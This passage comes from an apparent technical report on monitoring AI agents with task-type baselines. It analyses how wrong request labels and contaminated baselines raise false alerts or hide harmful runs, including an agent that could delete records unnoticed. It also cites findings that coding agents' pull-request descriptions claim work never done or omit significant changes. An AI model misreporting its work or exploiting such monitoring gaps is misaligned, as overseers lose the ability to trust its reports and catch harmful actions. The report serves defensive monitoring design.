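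These rates can't be applied directly to an effect monitor. Herzig and colleagues judged each type by the work that resolved the issue, which may differ from what the user asked for. If someone reports a fault and the developers find that only the manual is wrong, the label "bug" counts as an error, although it described the request fairly. The rates also vary by category. Only 2.8% of reports filed as feature requests turned out to be bugs. An organisation should therefore measure the error rate of each category separately, since "clean up" may be nearly always right even where "update" is unreliable.

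Recent studies of support tickets mostly report missing or uninformative values:

- TIGTA examined 2,642 high-priority IRS tickets. In 81% of them, the required field for the affected system was empty.
- Pidduck and Modigliani (2026), in *The Dataset Friction Framework*, studied 18,556 tickets at a European weather centre. In the larger of two projects, about 57% had only a catch-all label or the version number of a dataset. Staff also applied labels inconsistently, and some technical problems had licensing labels. Pidduck and Modigliani relied mainly on keyword searches of the ticket text instead.
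- Lê and Ait Bachir (2025), in *Learning to Prioritize IT Tickets*, used about 26,000 tickets from industry, and 94.7% had the same value for "impact". Whether or not that value is correct, it can hardly distinguish one ticket from another.
- *AskALCF* (2026), a paper on user support for supercomputers, found that 18% of the tickets marked complete were not resolved. It recommends sorting tickets again from their content.

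Agents now write many of these records. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared the descriptions of 23,247 pull requests with the code that agents had changed. Descriptions clearly mismatched the code in 1.7% of them, ranging from 0.4% for the agent Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. Routine maintenance, or "chore", had the highest rate of any task type, at 4.0%. The true rates are probably higher, because the detection method found only 55% of the mismatches in a hand-labelled sample. In a wider set of 432 full or partial mismatches, the most common fault was claiming work that the agent never did, but 22% of the descriptions left out significant changes, which is worse for a monitor.

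A code change can have a mismatched description and still have the right type. The agent usually doesn't assign the types in this kind of data. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) explains that researchers have had a language model assign them from the title and description, so a misleading description could also lead to a wrong type. Agents sometimes declare a type themselves. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found that 513 of 790 code changes by Claude began with a standard prefix such as "fix", but it accepted those prefixes without checking them.

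### Why the categories are wrong

Herzig and colleagues suspected, but did not test, that many wrong categories are default values that nobody changed. They note that many issue trackers set the type to "bug" by default. The reporter may not know enough to correct it, and the developer who fixes the issue has little reason to.

A short list of types also causes errors. In the two projects that used Bugzilla, a tracker with few types, 57% and 60% of the reports filed as feature requests were something else. In the three that used Jira, which has more types, the figure was between 0% and 9%. Language models make similar errors when they have few categories. Asad and colleagues describe an issue about the misspelling "Trasaction" in a program's code. A model with only a few categories labeled it a bug, while GenTag, which has 13, correctly labeled it "refactoring", which means tidying code without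 changing what it does.

Adding more options doesn't help if developers don't know what they mean. *ComBeautify* (2026) reports that unclear definitions and custom types leave developers unsure which prefix to give a code change. A field that accepts only one value also can't fully describe work of more than one type. *Detecting Multiple Semantic Concerns in Tangled Code Commits* (2026) gives the example of a change that both fixes a fault and alters the automated build. A single prefix would record only one of these.

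Some ticket categories are accurate but don't identify the task type. ServiceNow's *Change types* (2024) describes three types of change request, "standard", "normal" and "emergency", which determine the approvals a change needs. An emergency change might install a small security patch or restore an entire database, so the monitor can't use the change type to choose a baseline. A standard change is more useful because it follows a documented procedure and can come from a pre-approved template, which the monitor can link to a task type.

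Timing can also make a label unsuitable for choosing the baseline. In the company data used by *Comparison of Information Retrieval Techniques Applied to IT Support Tickets* (2025), staff add the category only after they close the ticket, so it isn't available when a run starts. If the monitor waited for it, the effects of the run could determine the label. The prefixes that agents give their own code changes have the same problem, because the agent writes them after doing the work.

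People also have reasons to choose the wrong category. UW–Madison DoIT's *Change Request Types, Statuses, and Lifecycle* (2026) states that standard and emergency changes need no approval, so a person in a hurry might prefer them. The university limits this for standard changes by requiring an approved template. At Stanford's IT department, UIT, users cannot select the "Expedited" type themselves. The system assigns it when a request arrives too late for the normal lead time.

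Instructions alone may not fix a neglected field. After an audit in 2022, the IRS trained its staff to code and document tickets, but TIGTA found similar problems in the new system. Staff were skipping the required quality reviews, and the software did not validate their entries when they reassigned a ticket. Teams may also leave a field empty on purpose. *Smells Depend on the Context* (2026), based on interviews with 26 software practitioners, treats an empty "priority" field as a workaround that is only sometimes a problem.

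### Combining the category with the text

A category is *controlled* if a program or an approved template sets it and neither the requester nor the agent can change it. The monitor can normally trust a controlled category, with the classifier as a check. Other categories need more caution. The following procedure covers both:

1. Before the agent acts, copy the category into the run's log, along with who or what set it.
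2. Convert the category to a task type using a fixed table. Leave the type blank if the category covers very different effects, as "emergency change" does.
3. Run the request classifier on the user's text.
4. If the type is blank or the join failed, use the classifier's label.
5. If the category and the classifier agree, use that type.
6. If they disagree and the category is controlled, use the category and notify the person who maintains the job, form or template.
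7. If they disagree and the category is not controlled, apply the lower of the two limits for each kind of effect. If the agent can't do what the text asks within those limits, have a person confirm the type before the run starts.

In the hand-labelled sample from Asad and colleagues, agreement between GenTag and the issue tracker was a good sign that the tracker's label was right. The tracker had labelled all 382 issues as bugs, and about 31% of those labels were wrong. The error rate was 4% where GenTag agreed with the tracker and 85% for the roughly 130 issues where it disagreed. The check costs about $0.0003 per issue.

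These figures don't justify automatically using the classifier's label whenever it disagrees with the ticket's. GenTag was wrong in 15% of the disagreements, and telling bugs from other issues is a different task from predicting effects. Switching automatically would also let a ticket's wording raise the monitor's threshold without anyone's approval.

Suppose a ticket for the customer records agent has the category "update" and the text "Please delete these 40 accounts, which closed in 2023." The classifier returns "clean up" with a probability of 0.94. The requester picked the category from a menu that defaults to "update", so the category is not controlled. Past "update" runs deleted nothing, and the threshold for that type is 12 changed records, compared with 150 for "clean up". The monitor applies the lower limits of 12 changed records and no deletions. The agent can't delete 40 accounts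 within those limits, so the monitor prompts the person responsible for the customer records to confirm the type.

If that person wants the accounts deleted, they change the type to "clean up", and the 40 deletions raise no alert. If they only want the accounts marked as closed, the requester rewrites the ticket. If the run starts before anyone answers, the first deletion raises an alert. When a manager has already approved the ticket as an update, the question should go to that manager, because the approval did not cover deletion.

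When a request from a scheduled job that always does updates causes the same disagreement, probably either someone has edited the job's stored request or the classifier has misread it, since nobody chose the wrong item from a menu. The monitor keeps the "update" limits, and the job's owner checks the stored request.

The organisation should record the disagreements and review them in groups. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on labelling documents with language models, sorts recurring errors by whether the fault lies in the written definition, the model or the reference label, which here is the ticket's category. If requests to "close" an account keep causing disagreements, the definitions of "update" and "clean up" probably need a sentence on closing accounts. If most of the errors come from tickets left on the default category, the organisation can remove the default and make people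 choose.

*On the feasibility of automated prediction of bug and non-bug issues* (2020) suggests another remedy, in which a model reads the text and sets a default category that the user can change. This could make the categories more accurate, but it weakens the check. If the same classifier fills in the field and later verifies it, the two results will agree even when both are wrong. The log should therefore record whether a person chose the category or just accepted the suggestion, and the monitor should not count an accepted suggestion as independent evidence.

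## How a wrong label causes false and missed alerts

Some task labels will be wrong, whether they come from a classifier or a ticket field. A wrong label selects the wrong threshold, and the consequences depend on which two task types were confused. Some mistakes trigger an alert on nearly every run they affect, while others prevent alerts on harmful runs. Overall label accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well the monitor works.

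### From label errors to alert rates

An ordinary run raises a false alert if its effect exceeds the threshold for its label, whatever its true type. The false-alert rate adds up every combination of true type t and label l:

False-alert rate = Σₜ Σₗ P(t) × P(l | t) × P(effect exceeds τ(l) | t)

Here P(t) is the share of ordinary runs that truly belong to type t, and τ(l) is the threshold that label l selects. The middle term comes from the *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the classifier assigns each label to runs of each true type. An organisation can estimate this matrix by reviewing a sample of runs. The last term is how often ordinary runs of type t exceed τ(l). When the label is right, this is the rate, such as 1%, that the organisation chose when it set the percentile.

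The detection rate is the share of harmful runs that raise an alert, and its formula has the same structure:

Detection rate = Σₜ Σₗ P(t | harmful) × P(l | t, harmful) × P(effect exceeds τ(l) | t, harmful)

In this formula, t is the type of work the user asked for, not the type the agent's actions resemble. The middle term needs its own figures because harmful runs may get wrong labels more often than ordinary ones.

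Both formulas assume that, among requests of the same true type, the label does not depend on the size of the effect. This is only roughly true. For example, if users tend to phrase their largest updates like clean-ups, some wrong labels will happen to select a suitable threshold, and the first formula will slightly overestimate false alerts.

### An example with 10,000 ordinary runs

This example uses the same three task types as the customer records example, with new invented figures. Of a company's 10,000 ordinary runs, 70% are "inspect", 25% are "update" and 5% are "clean up". The company set its thresholds using correctly labelled runs, so 1% of each type's runs exceed that type's threshold. That rate is realistic, since *Skynet* (2026), a system that looks for anomalies in agents' workflows, had a target false-alert rate below 1% and reached about 0.89% on ordinary workflows not used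 for training.

The threshold for "inspect" is zero changed records. Ordinary update runs exceed it 90% of the time (in the rest, the entry was already correct), and clean-up runs exceed it 99% of the time. The threshold for "update" is 12 changed records. Clean-up runs exceed it 60% of the time, and the rest remove only a handful of records. Inspect runs never exceed the threshold for "update" or "clean up", and update runs never exceed the one for "clean up".

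The classifier correctly labels 96% of inspect requests, 92% of update requests and 86% of clean-up requests. The table shows which labels the runs get and how many false alerts result.

| True type | Labelled "inspect" | Labelled "update" | Labelled "clean up" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | 6,720 runs, 67.2 alerts | 210 runs, no alerts | 70 runs, no alerts |
| Update | 150 runs, 135 alerts | 2,300 runs, 23 alerts | 50 runs, no alerts |
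| Clean up | 20 runs, 19.8 alerts | 50 runs, 30 alerts | 430 runs, 4.3 alerts |

The labels are right for 9,450 runs, or 94.5%. With perfect labels, the monitor would raise 100 false alerts, but with these labels it raises about 279. Nearly all of the increase comes from 220 runs whose label is too narrow, which sets the threshold too low for the work. These runs produce about 185 false alerts, while the 330 runs whose label is too broad produce none.

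A small share of wrong labels can have such a large effect because the company set its thresholds to raise very few alerts. An update run has a 1% chance of a false alert with the right label and a 90% chance with the label "inspect". To keep label errors from doubling the number of false alerts, the company would have to reduce runs with a too-narrow label from 2.2% to about 1.2% of all runs.

The company could reduce false alerts even with less accurate labels. Suppose it adjusts the classifier to label only 3% of update requests "inspect", but the classifier now labels 6% of inspect requests "update". Accuracy falls to about 93%, but false alerts also fall, from 279 to about 210.

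### When harmful runs are rare

Now add 20 requests to inspect records on which the agent wrongly deletes some, with effects as large as those of a clean-up run. If every label were right, the monitor would catch 99% of them. With the classifier's usual errors on inspect requests, the detection rate is

0.96 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.60 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 96.9%

The company loses less than half a detection on average. The larger loss is in how much an alert means. If π is the share of all runs that are harmful, the share of alerts that are real is

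π × detection rate / (π × detection rate + (1 − π) × false-alert rate)

With perfect labels, about 20 of 120 alerts are real, or 16.5%. With the classifier's labels, about 19 of 299 are real, or 6.5%, so investigators will find nothing wrong 14 times for every harmful run they find.

Computer security has long had this problem. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector because attacks are so rare compared with ordinary activity. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that the argument still holds and that people still have no clear idea of how low the rate must be. By the formula, for half the alerts in the example to be real, the monitor could raise only about 19 false alerts in 10,000 ordinary runs, a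 rate of 0.19%. The company couldn't reach that rate with thresholds at the 99th percentile, even if its labels were perfect.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found the same difficulty in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, which looked for customer service runs in which the agent failed without reporting an error. Their detector measured how far the model's internal states were from those in successful runs. If a detector like this flags 10% of good runs and catches 63% of failures, a quarter of its alerts are real when 5% of runs fail, but only 6% when 1% fail. They conclude that such a monitor should rank runs for people to review, not replace the review. A company with 299 alerts could rank them by how far each run exceeded its threshold, although wrong labels would still put some ordinary clean-ups near the top.

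### When the same wording misleads the agent and the classifier

The 96.9% figure assumes, perhaps too optimistically, that harmful runs get wrong labels no more often than other inspect requests. If a user writes "Go through the duplicates from last month's import" and wants only a list, the agent may take this as an instruction to delete them. The classifier may make the same mistake for the same reason, particularly if it uses a similar language model.

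Suppose that such wording sends 30% of the 20 harmful requests to "clean up" and 3% to "update". The detection rate becomes

0.67 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.01 ≈ 68%

Label accuracy across all runs has hardly changed, because only 20 requests are involved. An organisation that tests its classifier on a random sample of requests would probably not notice the change.

The next table compares these results with those of a monitor that uses a single threshold, the 99th percentile of all runs. In this company, the 100 runs with the largest effects are all clean-ups, so a fifth of clean-ups exceed the threshold. A fifth of the harmful runs also exceed it.

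| Monitor | False alerts | Detection rate | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, no labels | 100 | 20% | 4% |
| Perfect labels | 100 | 99% | 16.5% |
| 94.5% of labels correct | 279 | 96.9% | 6.5% |
| Same, with ambiguous harmful requests | 279 | 68% | 4.7% |

In this example, using even poor labels catches far more harmful runs than using none. The classifier would have to label about 80% of the harmful requests as "clean up" before the single threshold caught as many. The single threshold causes fewer false alerts, though, and a company might reasonably prefer it if harmful runs were rarer or smaller. If the effects of different task types overlapped heavily, labels would improve detection less, but wrong labels would also cause fewer false alerts.

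### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

In the example, a label that is too narrow causes false alerts, and one that is too broad causes missed alerts. *Out of Context* describes similar errors in anomaly detection generally. A detector will mask anomalies if it judges an observation by the context that fits it best, and will exaggerate ordinary deviations if it uses the context that fits worst.

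A label that is too narrow is also more likely to be noticed than one that is too broad. When an update run labelled "inspect" raises an alert, someone investigates and can see that the label was wrong. When an inspect run is labelled "clean up", the agent usually behaves properly, so the high threshold makes no difference. If the agent does delete something, the deletion raises no alert. A company that corrects its classifier only from investigated alerts will therefore keep finding labels that are too narrow. Each correction will push the classifier towards broader labels, which reduces complaints but can also cause more missed alerts.

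Weighting the errors by their consequences is better. Noyan did this for classifiers that predict which permissions an agent needs. Each unneeded permission counted as 3 points if it was in the riskiest group, 2 if it was in the middle group and 1 if it was in the safest. RoBERTa-large averaged 0.63 points per task and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 1.12, although their F1 scores were nearly equal.

With stricter cut-offs for RoBERTa-large, three of the 15 permissions accounted for 58% of the unneeded grants, while wrongful denials were spread almost evenly over twelve. Noyan then replaced the classifier with a fixed list of allowed cases for one permission, sending email outside the company. This raised precision from 0.915 to 0.940 and reduced the share of tasks that lacked a needed permission from 21% to 18%. If label errors follow the same pattern, a company could prevent many of the dangerous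 ones by handling a few confusions separately, such as that between "inspect" and "clean up".

Designers make the same choice between the two errors when they define a fallback type. Du and colleagues explain that RATION lets a request that matches no category use every available tool and gives it the highest thresholds of any category. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (2026) describes a system that instead gives read-only access to sessions its classifier cannot label confidently. These sessions, typed "Unknown", make up about 12% of the total. RATION's default avoids interrupting unusual work but weakens the category limits on the requests its classifier is least able to categorize. The read-only default will obstruct some legitimate sessions, and users will soon notice.

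### Tests with a wrong context

Hardly any published research tests what happens when an agent monitor gets the wrong task label. The closest test used a simulated chemical plant that makes different grades of product. Islam and Carden (2026), in *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained one detector for each of three operating modes and another on all three together. Each detector's threshold was the 95th percentile of its errors on normal data. They then switched the plant to a different mode without updating the monitor, so it applied the wrong detector.

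The detectors for single modes raised an alert every time, while the shared detector did so in as few as 2 of 9 runs. Islam and Carden count these alerts as successes, because an unannounced change of mode could be an attack. For a task-type monitor, they would be false alerts, because the plant was operating in a normal mode and only the monitor's mode label was wrong. If an agent's task types differ as sharply as these modes, every wrong label will cause a false alert.

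Labels in the example divide into narrow and broad because the task types are nested, so whatever is normal for "inspect" is also normal for "update" and "clean up". The plant's chemical grades are not nested, and a wrong mode caused alerts in both directions. Task types that differ in kind behave more like the plant's grades. If "notify" runs send emails and "clean up" runs delete records, confusing them causes false alerts either way, provided that the monitor limits each kind of effect separately. The monitor can still miss alerts on requests that only read data, because almost any wrong label gives them a larger allowance.

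Naagarajan and Streif found that a failed run was longer than a successful one 74% of the time in airline tasks but only 46% of the time in retail tasks, slightly less often than chance. A monitor that applied the airline baseline to a retail run would treat length as a sign of failure, even though length barely predicts failure there.

*Unsupervised Contextual Anomaly Detection using Joint Deep Variational Generative Models* (2019) reports a more reassuring result. It took 10,000 normal observations and randomly distorted some of their attributes. Distorting every context attribute caused fewer alerts than distorting just two behavioural attributes. But because all the observations were originally normal, this part of the test could reveal false alerts but not missed ones. A wrong context can also have little effect on a model simply because the model makes little use of context, whereas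 a monitor that looks up a threshold by task label depends directly on that label.

### How mislabelled runs distort the baseline

So far the company has built its baselines from correctly labelled runs. In practice, it would probably use the classifier to label past runs too, and those labels would contain the same errors. Only 170 of the 6,890 runs labelled "inspect" (2.5%) are really updates or clean-ups, but they are concentrated at the top of the distribution, where the threshold is.

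Only the 69 runs that changed the most records lie above the 99th percentile. About 155 of the 170 misplaced runs changed at least one record, so the threshold for "inspect" can no longer be zero. If update runs change about five records on average, clean-ups about 30, and the few inspect runs that change anything only one or two, the threshold rises to about six. An agent could then delete five records on every request for information without raising an alert.

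More generally, let ε be the share of misplaced runs and α the share of runs that the threshold is meant to leave above it. If the misplaced runs all have larger effects than the genuine ones, two cases follow:

- If ε is greater than α, the threshold lies among the misplaced runs.
- If ε is smaller than α, the share of genuine runs above the threshold is (α − ε) / (1 − ε).

At the 95th percentile, α is 5%, and the formula gives 2.6%. The threshold therefore moves from the 95th to about the 97th percentile of genuine inspect runs, a much smaller shift. In the example, the threshold stays at zero because only 3.2% of the runs labelled "inspect" changed any records.

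RATION's use of the 95th percentile gives it some protection against wrong labels. The hand check of 100 of its category assignments is less reassuring, because a classifier with a 3% error rate would pass such a check about one time in 20. A 3% error rate could be enough to distort a 99th percentile.

Mislabelled runs with small effects change the threshold much less. Of the 550 runs labelled "clean up", 120 (22%) are really inspect or update runs. They lower the threshold slightly, so 1.3% of genuine clean-ups exceed it instead of 1%. A few wrong labels can therefore distort a narrow type's threshold more than many wrong labels distort a broad type's.

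### Fewer false alerts, but less detection

If the baseline is built from the classifier's labels, about 1% of the runs under each label exceed that label's threshold by construction, so the company is back to about 100 false alerts instead of 279. But in the example, most of the false alerts under the label "inspect" would fall on updates, and genuine inspect runs would raise almost none. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows more generally that thresholds calculated group by group guarantee the error rate for the groups the system assigned, not for the true types.

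If about 80% of clean-up-sized effects exceed the new threshold of six, the detection rate for the 20 harmful runs falls from 96.9% to about 78%. With the ambiguous wording as well, it falls to about 55%. Labelling past runs with the same classifier as new requests therefore keeps the number of alerts predictable, but fewer harmful runs are detected because the baseline includes the classifier's mistakes as normal.

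Unnoticed harmful runs have the same effect as misplaced ones, and researchers have studied this form of contamination much more. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, tested it on six image collections, where the task was to spot outliers, or pictures that did not belong. They mixed a few outliers into the reference data and used the mixed data to set a threshold. The table gives averages over the six collections. "Extra detections" is how many more outliers they would have caught with a clean reference set.

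| Outliers in the reference data | False-alert rate, target 1% | Extra detections, target 1% | Extra detections, target 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 17% | 6% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 55% | 24% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 96% | 45% |

With 5% contamination and a false-alert target of 1%, a clean reference set would have caught almost twice as many outliers as the contaminated one. The loss was smaller at the looser target, as the calculation for the 95th percentile suggests. The false-alert rate doesn't reveal this loss, because it falls below the target. A company that sees few alerts on its "inspect" runs can't tell from that alone whether the agent is behaving well or the baseline counts its misbehaviour as normal.

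*Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for particle physics and lists the exceptions. The false-alarm rate can exceed its target if the contamination is deliberate, if the contaminating cases have low scores, or if those cases are also in the data used to train the scoring model. The misplaced runs in the "clean up" baseline are a mild example of the second exception.

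Splitting the history by task type may make contamination worse. *Serial-OE* (2025), a study of detecting machine faults by sound, suggests that one model shared across several machine types may tolerate contaminated data better than a separate model for each. The same is plausible for task types, because a few bad runs that would hardly affect a large baseline can dominate the tail of a small one.

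### Robust thresholds

The simplest remedy is to use statistics that a few extreme runs can't move far. A threshold at the mean plus three standard deviations is a bad choice. In the example, the 170 misplaced runs, mainly the 20 clean-ups among them, would raise it from nearly zero to about eight records. The median and the median absolute deviation (the typical distance from the median) would both stay at zero.

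The company can also choose a percentile that allows for label errors, by keeping α well above the expected share of misplaced high-effect runs. For "inspect", that means the 95th percentile. For a type with fewer zero-effect runs, the lower percentile will cause more false alerts, up to 5% of its runs. If the request itself rules out an effect, the company can use a fixed limit, which wrong labels in the history can't change.

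If the monitor uses a more elaborate detector than a percentile, its resistance to contaminated data depends on the method. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) trained 11 detectors on data from a water treatment testbed, to which they added attack data equal to 1% to 10% of the normal data. Detectors that compare each case with its nearest neighbours, or with the local density of cases, deteriorated most. Simpler methods based on histograms, principal components or random splits of the data stayed relatively stable. A detector's performance on clean data did not predict its resistance to contamination. However, all 11 thresholds were set using clean validation data, so the test did not measure how contamination damages the threshold itself. *TACTIC for Navigating the Unknown* (2026) also found that density-based methods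 deteriorated most, and that a model did better if its earlier training had included contaminated examples.

Many robust methods need an estimate of what fraction of the data is contaminated. In *Impact of Inaccurate Contamination Ratio on Robust Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Masakuna, Nkashama and colleagues (2024) gave such methods wrong estimates on six datasets and found that this did little harm and sometimes helped. A rough estimate from the confusion matrix may therefore be enough.

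### Reviewing the runs behind the threshold

Deleting the most extreme runs from each baseline without checking them can cause false alerts. Bashari and colleagues tested this approach by removing as many of the highest-scoring cases as there were outliers. With 5% contamination and a target false-alert rate of 1%, the actual rate rose to 3.6%, because the method also removed unusual but genuine cases. Some genuine clean-ups are very large, and if the baseline excludes them, the next one will trigger a false alert.

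The better method, Label-Trim, has a person check the highest-scoring cases and remove only the confirmed outliers. With 50 checks and a target false-alert rate of 1%, it recovered all the lost detections at 1% contamination and about four-fifths of them at 5%, while keeping false alerts at or below the target. Using the 50 checks to build a small clean baseline from a random sample detected nothing, because 50 cases are too few to establish a 99th percentile.

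The example company would need more than 50 checks. Removing the 50 largest misplaced runs from the "inspect" baseline would lower the threshold only from six records to about four. Bringing it back to zero would require checking all 222 "inspect" runs that changed anything, which is only 3% of the baseline. Label-Trim's mathematical guarantee covers only about the 69 highest runs in a baseline of this size, but in one experiment Bashari and colleagues exceeded the equivalent limit and false alerts stayed under control.

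The reviewer should read the request before looking at the effects, and then do one of three things with the run:

- If the label is wrong and the agent did what the user asked, move the run to the baseline of its true type.
- If the agent did something the user did not ask for, remove the run from every baseline.
- If the label and the effects are both appropriate, keep the run, however large its effects are.

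Moving mislabelled runs restores the correct threshold but brings back the 279 false alerts, because new requests will still get wrong labels. The company can then reduce those alerts by correcting the labels that cause them. Updates labelled "inspect" cause 135 of the 185 alerts from labels that are too narrow, so better descriptions of these two types might remove many of them.

A stricter approach is to build the baseline only from runs the company has good reason to trust. Naagarajan and Streif built their reference entirely from successful runs, which a company can recognise from later outcomes, and set the alert threshold on those runs alone. They had only 64 such runs out of 660, and for their main results they let the monitor flag 10% of good runs. A company could start with a small trusted set and a loose threshold, then tighten the threshold as it confirms more runs. It should also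 check the trusted runs' labels, because a successful clean-up still doesn't belong in the baseline for "inspect".

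## Handling uncertain, mixed and changing tasks

A user tells a customer records agent to "tidy up the Patel account". The user may want the details corrected, old and duplicate records deleted, or only a report on what is out of date. The classifier returns probabilities of 0.6 for "update", 0.3 for "clean up" and 0.1 for "inspect", and the agent then deletes 40 records. Whether the monitor raises an alert depends on how it turns these probabilities into one baseline.

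### Choosing a baseline from several probabilities

Take the company with 10,000 ordinary runs again. Suppose that the chance of an ordinary run deleting at least 40 records is 0.002 for an update, 0.30 for a clean-up and 0.0001 for an inspection, and that the monitor raises an alert when this chance is below 1%. The monitor could use the most probable type, the strictest plausible type, the loosest plausible type, or a mixture that weights each type by its probability:

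0.6 × 0.002 + 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.091

| Rule | Chance of 40 deletions | Alert? | Ordinary runs with this wording that raise an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable type (update) | 0.002 | Yes | 18.6% |
| Strictest plausible type (inspect) | 0.0001 | Yes | 83.8% |
| Loosest plausible type (clean up) | 0.30 | No | 0.3% |
| Weighted mixture | 0.091 | No | 1% |

The last column is based on the assumption that the probabilities are well calibrated, so that 600 of every 1,000 such requests are updates. Under the "inspect" baseline, nearly every run that corrects an entry raises an alert. Under the "update" baseline, most false alerts come from genuine clean-ups.

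The mixture keeps false alerts at the level the company chose, but almost 99% of its value of 0.091 comes from the possibility of a clean-up. In effect, the monitor raises no alert about the deletions because a clean-up would explain them, which is close to inferring the task from what the agent did. Even if the classifier gave "clean up" a probability of only 3%, the mixture's value would still be just above the 1% cut-off.

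None of these rules estimates the chance that the deletions were inappropriate, because the baselines describe only ordinary runs. If q is that chance, an alert is worth raising when

q × cost of a missed alert > (1 − q) × cost of a false alert

The value of q depends on how often the agent misreads such requests. Of 1,000 users who write "tidy up", 300 want a clean-up, and about 90 of their runs delete at least 40 records. If the agent mistakes 5% of the other 700 requests for clean-ups, about 10 more runs delete that many. Roughly one large deletion in ten is then inappropriate, and an alert is worthwhile if a missed alert is at least about nine times as bad as a false one. If the agent misreads half of the 700, more than half of the large deletions are inappropriate, and an alert is worthwhile even if both errors are equally bad.

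The strictest baseline therefore suits effects that nobody can reverse, if someone has time to check the alerts. The loosest suits effects that are easy to undo, such as changes in a staging area. Using the most probable type is reasonable when it is much more probable than the others and the two errors are about equally serious. The mixture suits a team that can investigate only a fixed number of alerts, but it needs calibrated probabilities and works badly if harmful runs are concentrated among ambiguous requests.

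Sometimes no task type is the strictest for every kind of effect. If a request could mean either "notify", which sends emails, or "clean up", which deletes records, the strictest baseline takes the lower limit for each effect. The agent is then not allowed to send or delete anything, so any useful run raises an alert. Asking the user is better in that case.

### Sets of types with guaranteed coverage

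The strictest and loosest rules both need a definition of "plausible". In the example, the result depends on whether a probability of 0.1 is enough to include "inspect". *Conformal prediction* sets this cut-off from data so that the resulting set of labels contains the right one with a chosen probability, whatever classifier produced the scores.

Den Hengst, Altmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition*, apply it to chatbots. The simplest version works as follows:

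1. Collect n labelled requests that the classifier did not see in training.
2. For each one, calculate a score of 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the correct type. A high score means the classifier was badly wrong.
3. Choose an error level α, such as 5%. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q̂.
4. For a new request, include every type whose probability is at least 1 − q̂.

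If the new request comes from the same population as the labelled ones, then

P(correct type is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

Suppose the company has 199 labelled requests. With α at 5%, q̂ is the 190th score. If that score is 0.75, the set includes every type with a probability of at least 0.25, which for the Patel request means "update" and "clean up". With α at 1%, q̂ is the 198th score. If that score is 0.93, the set also includes "inspect".

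The monitor can apply the strictest or loosest rule within the set. Under the loosest rule, a false alert can happen only if the set omits the correct type or the run exceeds that type's threshold. The false-alert rate is therefore at most α plus the usual 1%, or 6% in this example. Under the strictest rule, the threshold is no higher than the correct one if the set includes the correct type. For the Patel request, leaving out "inspect" makes "update" the strictest type, and the share of ordinary runs that raise an alert falls from 83.8% to 18.6%.

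The guarantee holds on average over all requests, not for each type. Clean-ups make up only 5% of this company's work, so with α at 5%, the sets could omit "clean up" from every genuine clean-up request and still meet the guarantee. The company can avoid this by calculating a separate q̂ for each type, which takes at least 19 labelled requests of that type for 95% coverage and 99 for 99%. Den Hengst and colleagues also describe a version that gives larger sets for harder requests, though its sets are also larger on average. They test whether a method adapts in this way by calculating coverage separately for each set size. A monitor should look first at sets with a single type, because nobody will question those labels.

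The guarantee also may not hold for harmful runs. If most of them come from ambiguous wording that is rare among the labelled requests, the sets may omit their correct type at a rate much higher than α.

A related method, *conformal risk control*, can treat some mistakes as worse than others. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), a paper on when a small model should pass work to a larger one, explains that the method limits the expected value of a loss instead of the chance of omitting the right label. The company could assign a larger loss to omitting "inspect" than to omitting "clean up", as long as adding types to a set never increases the loss. The paper also notes that a low calibration error gives no such guarantee, since it describes only average behaviour on the requests used to measure it.

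The method should apply to the request, not to each step the agent takes. As *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains, an agent's earlier decisions change the situations it meets later, so later steps may not resemble the ones used for calibration. Good calibration at every step also doesn't guarantee good calibration over the whole run.

### Asking the user

Den Hengst and colleagues use the size of the set to decide when to ask a question. If the set contains one intent, the chatbot proceeds. If it contains a few, the chatbot asks the user to choose between them. If it contains more than a fixed number, which they advise setting no higher than seven, the chatbot asks the user to rephrase or hands over to a person. A company with only three task types should probably treat a set that contains all three as too large, since the monitor can't use it to rule out any of them.

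They tested this on seven collections of requests, each with 12 to 175 intents, including one of Dutch banking requests. They report that it always beat simpler rules, such as offering the five most probable intents every time, and that it helped most with ambiguous requests. These tests measured whether the right intent was among the options, not whether users answered correctly.

*Conf-Gen* (2026) describes a chatbot that uses a language model to score how ambiguous a question is, then answers or asks for clarification based on the score. The method guarantees, with a probability the operator chooses, that the chatbot has asked enough before it answers. In a test on a collection of questions and clarifications, the chatbot asked more questions when this probability was higher.

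Asking users too many questions makes their answers less reliable. Gong and colleagues note that frequent confirmation prompts lead people to approve actions without careful thought. Tsai and Bagdasarian expect policies that fit the request to cause far less of this fatigue than fixed policies, but they have not tested it.

The company can skip asking the user which type of task they meant when all the plausible types have similar limits, because the answer would not change the alert. If the company can hold an action before it takes effect, it can also wait to ask until the agent proposes something that one of the plausible types forbids. For 1,000 "tidy up" requests, asking only before the first deletion would take about 335 questions instead of 1,000, covering the 300 genuine clean-ups and the 35 requests that the agent misreads in the 5% case. Users who wanted only a report could still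 get unwanted corrections, but those are usually easier to undo than deletions.

The question should describe effects rather than name task types: "Should the agent only report problems, correct the details, or also delete old and duplicate records?" A user can answer that without knowing the company's definition of "clean up". If nobody is available to answer, as with an overnight job, the monitor should apply the strictest plausible limits.

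### Comparing fallback rules

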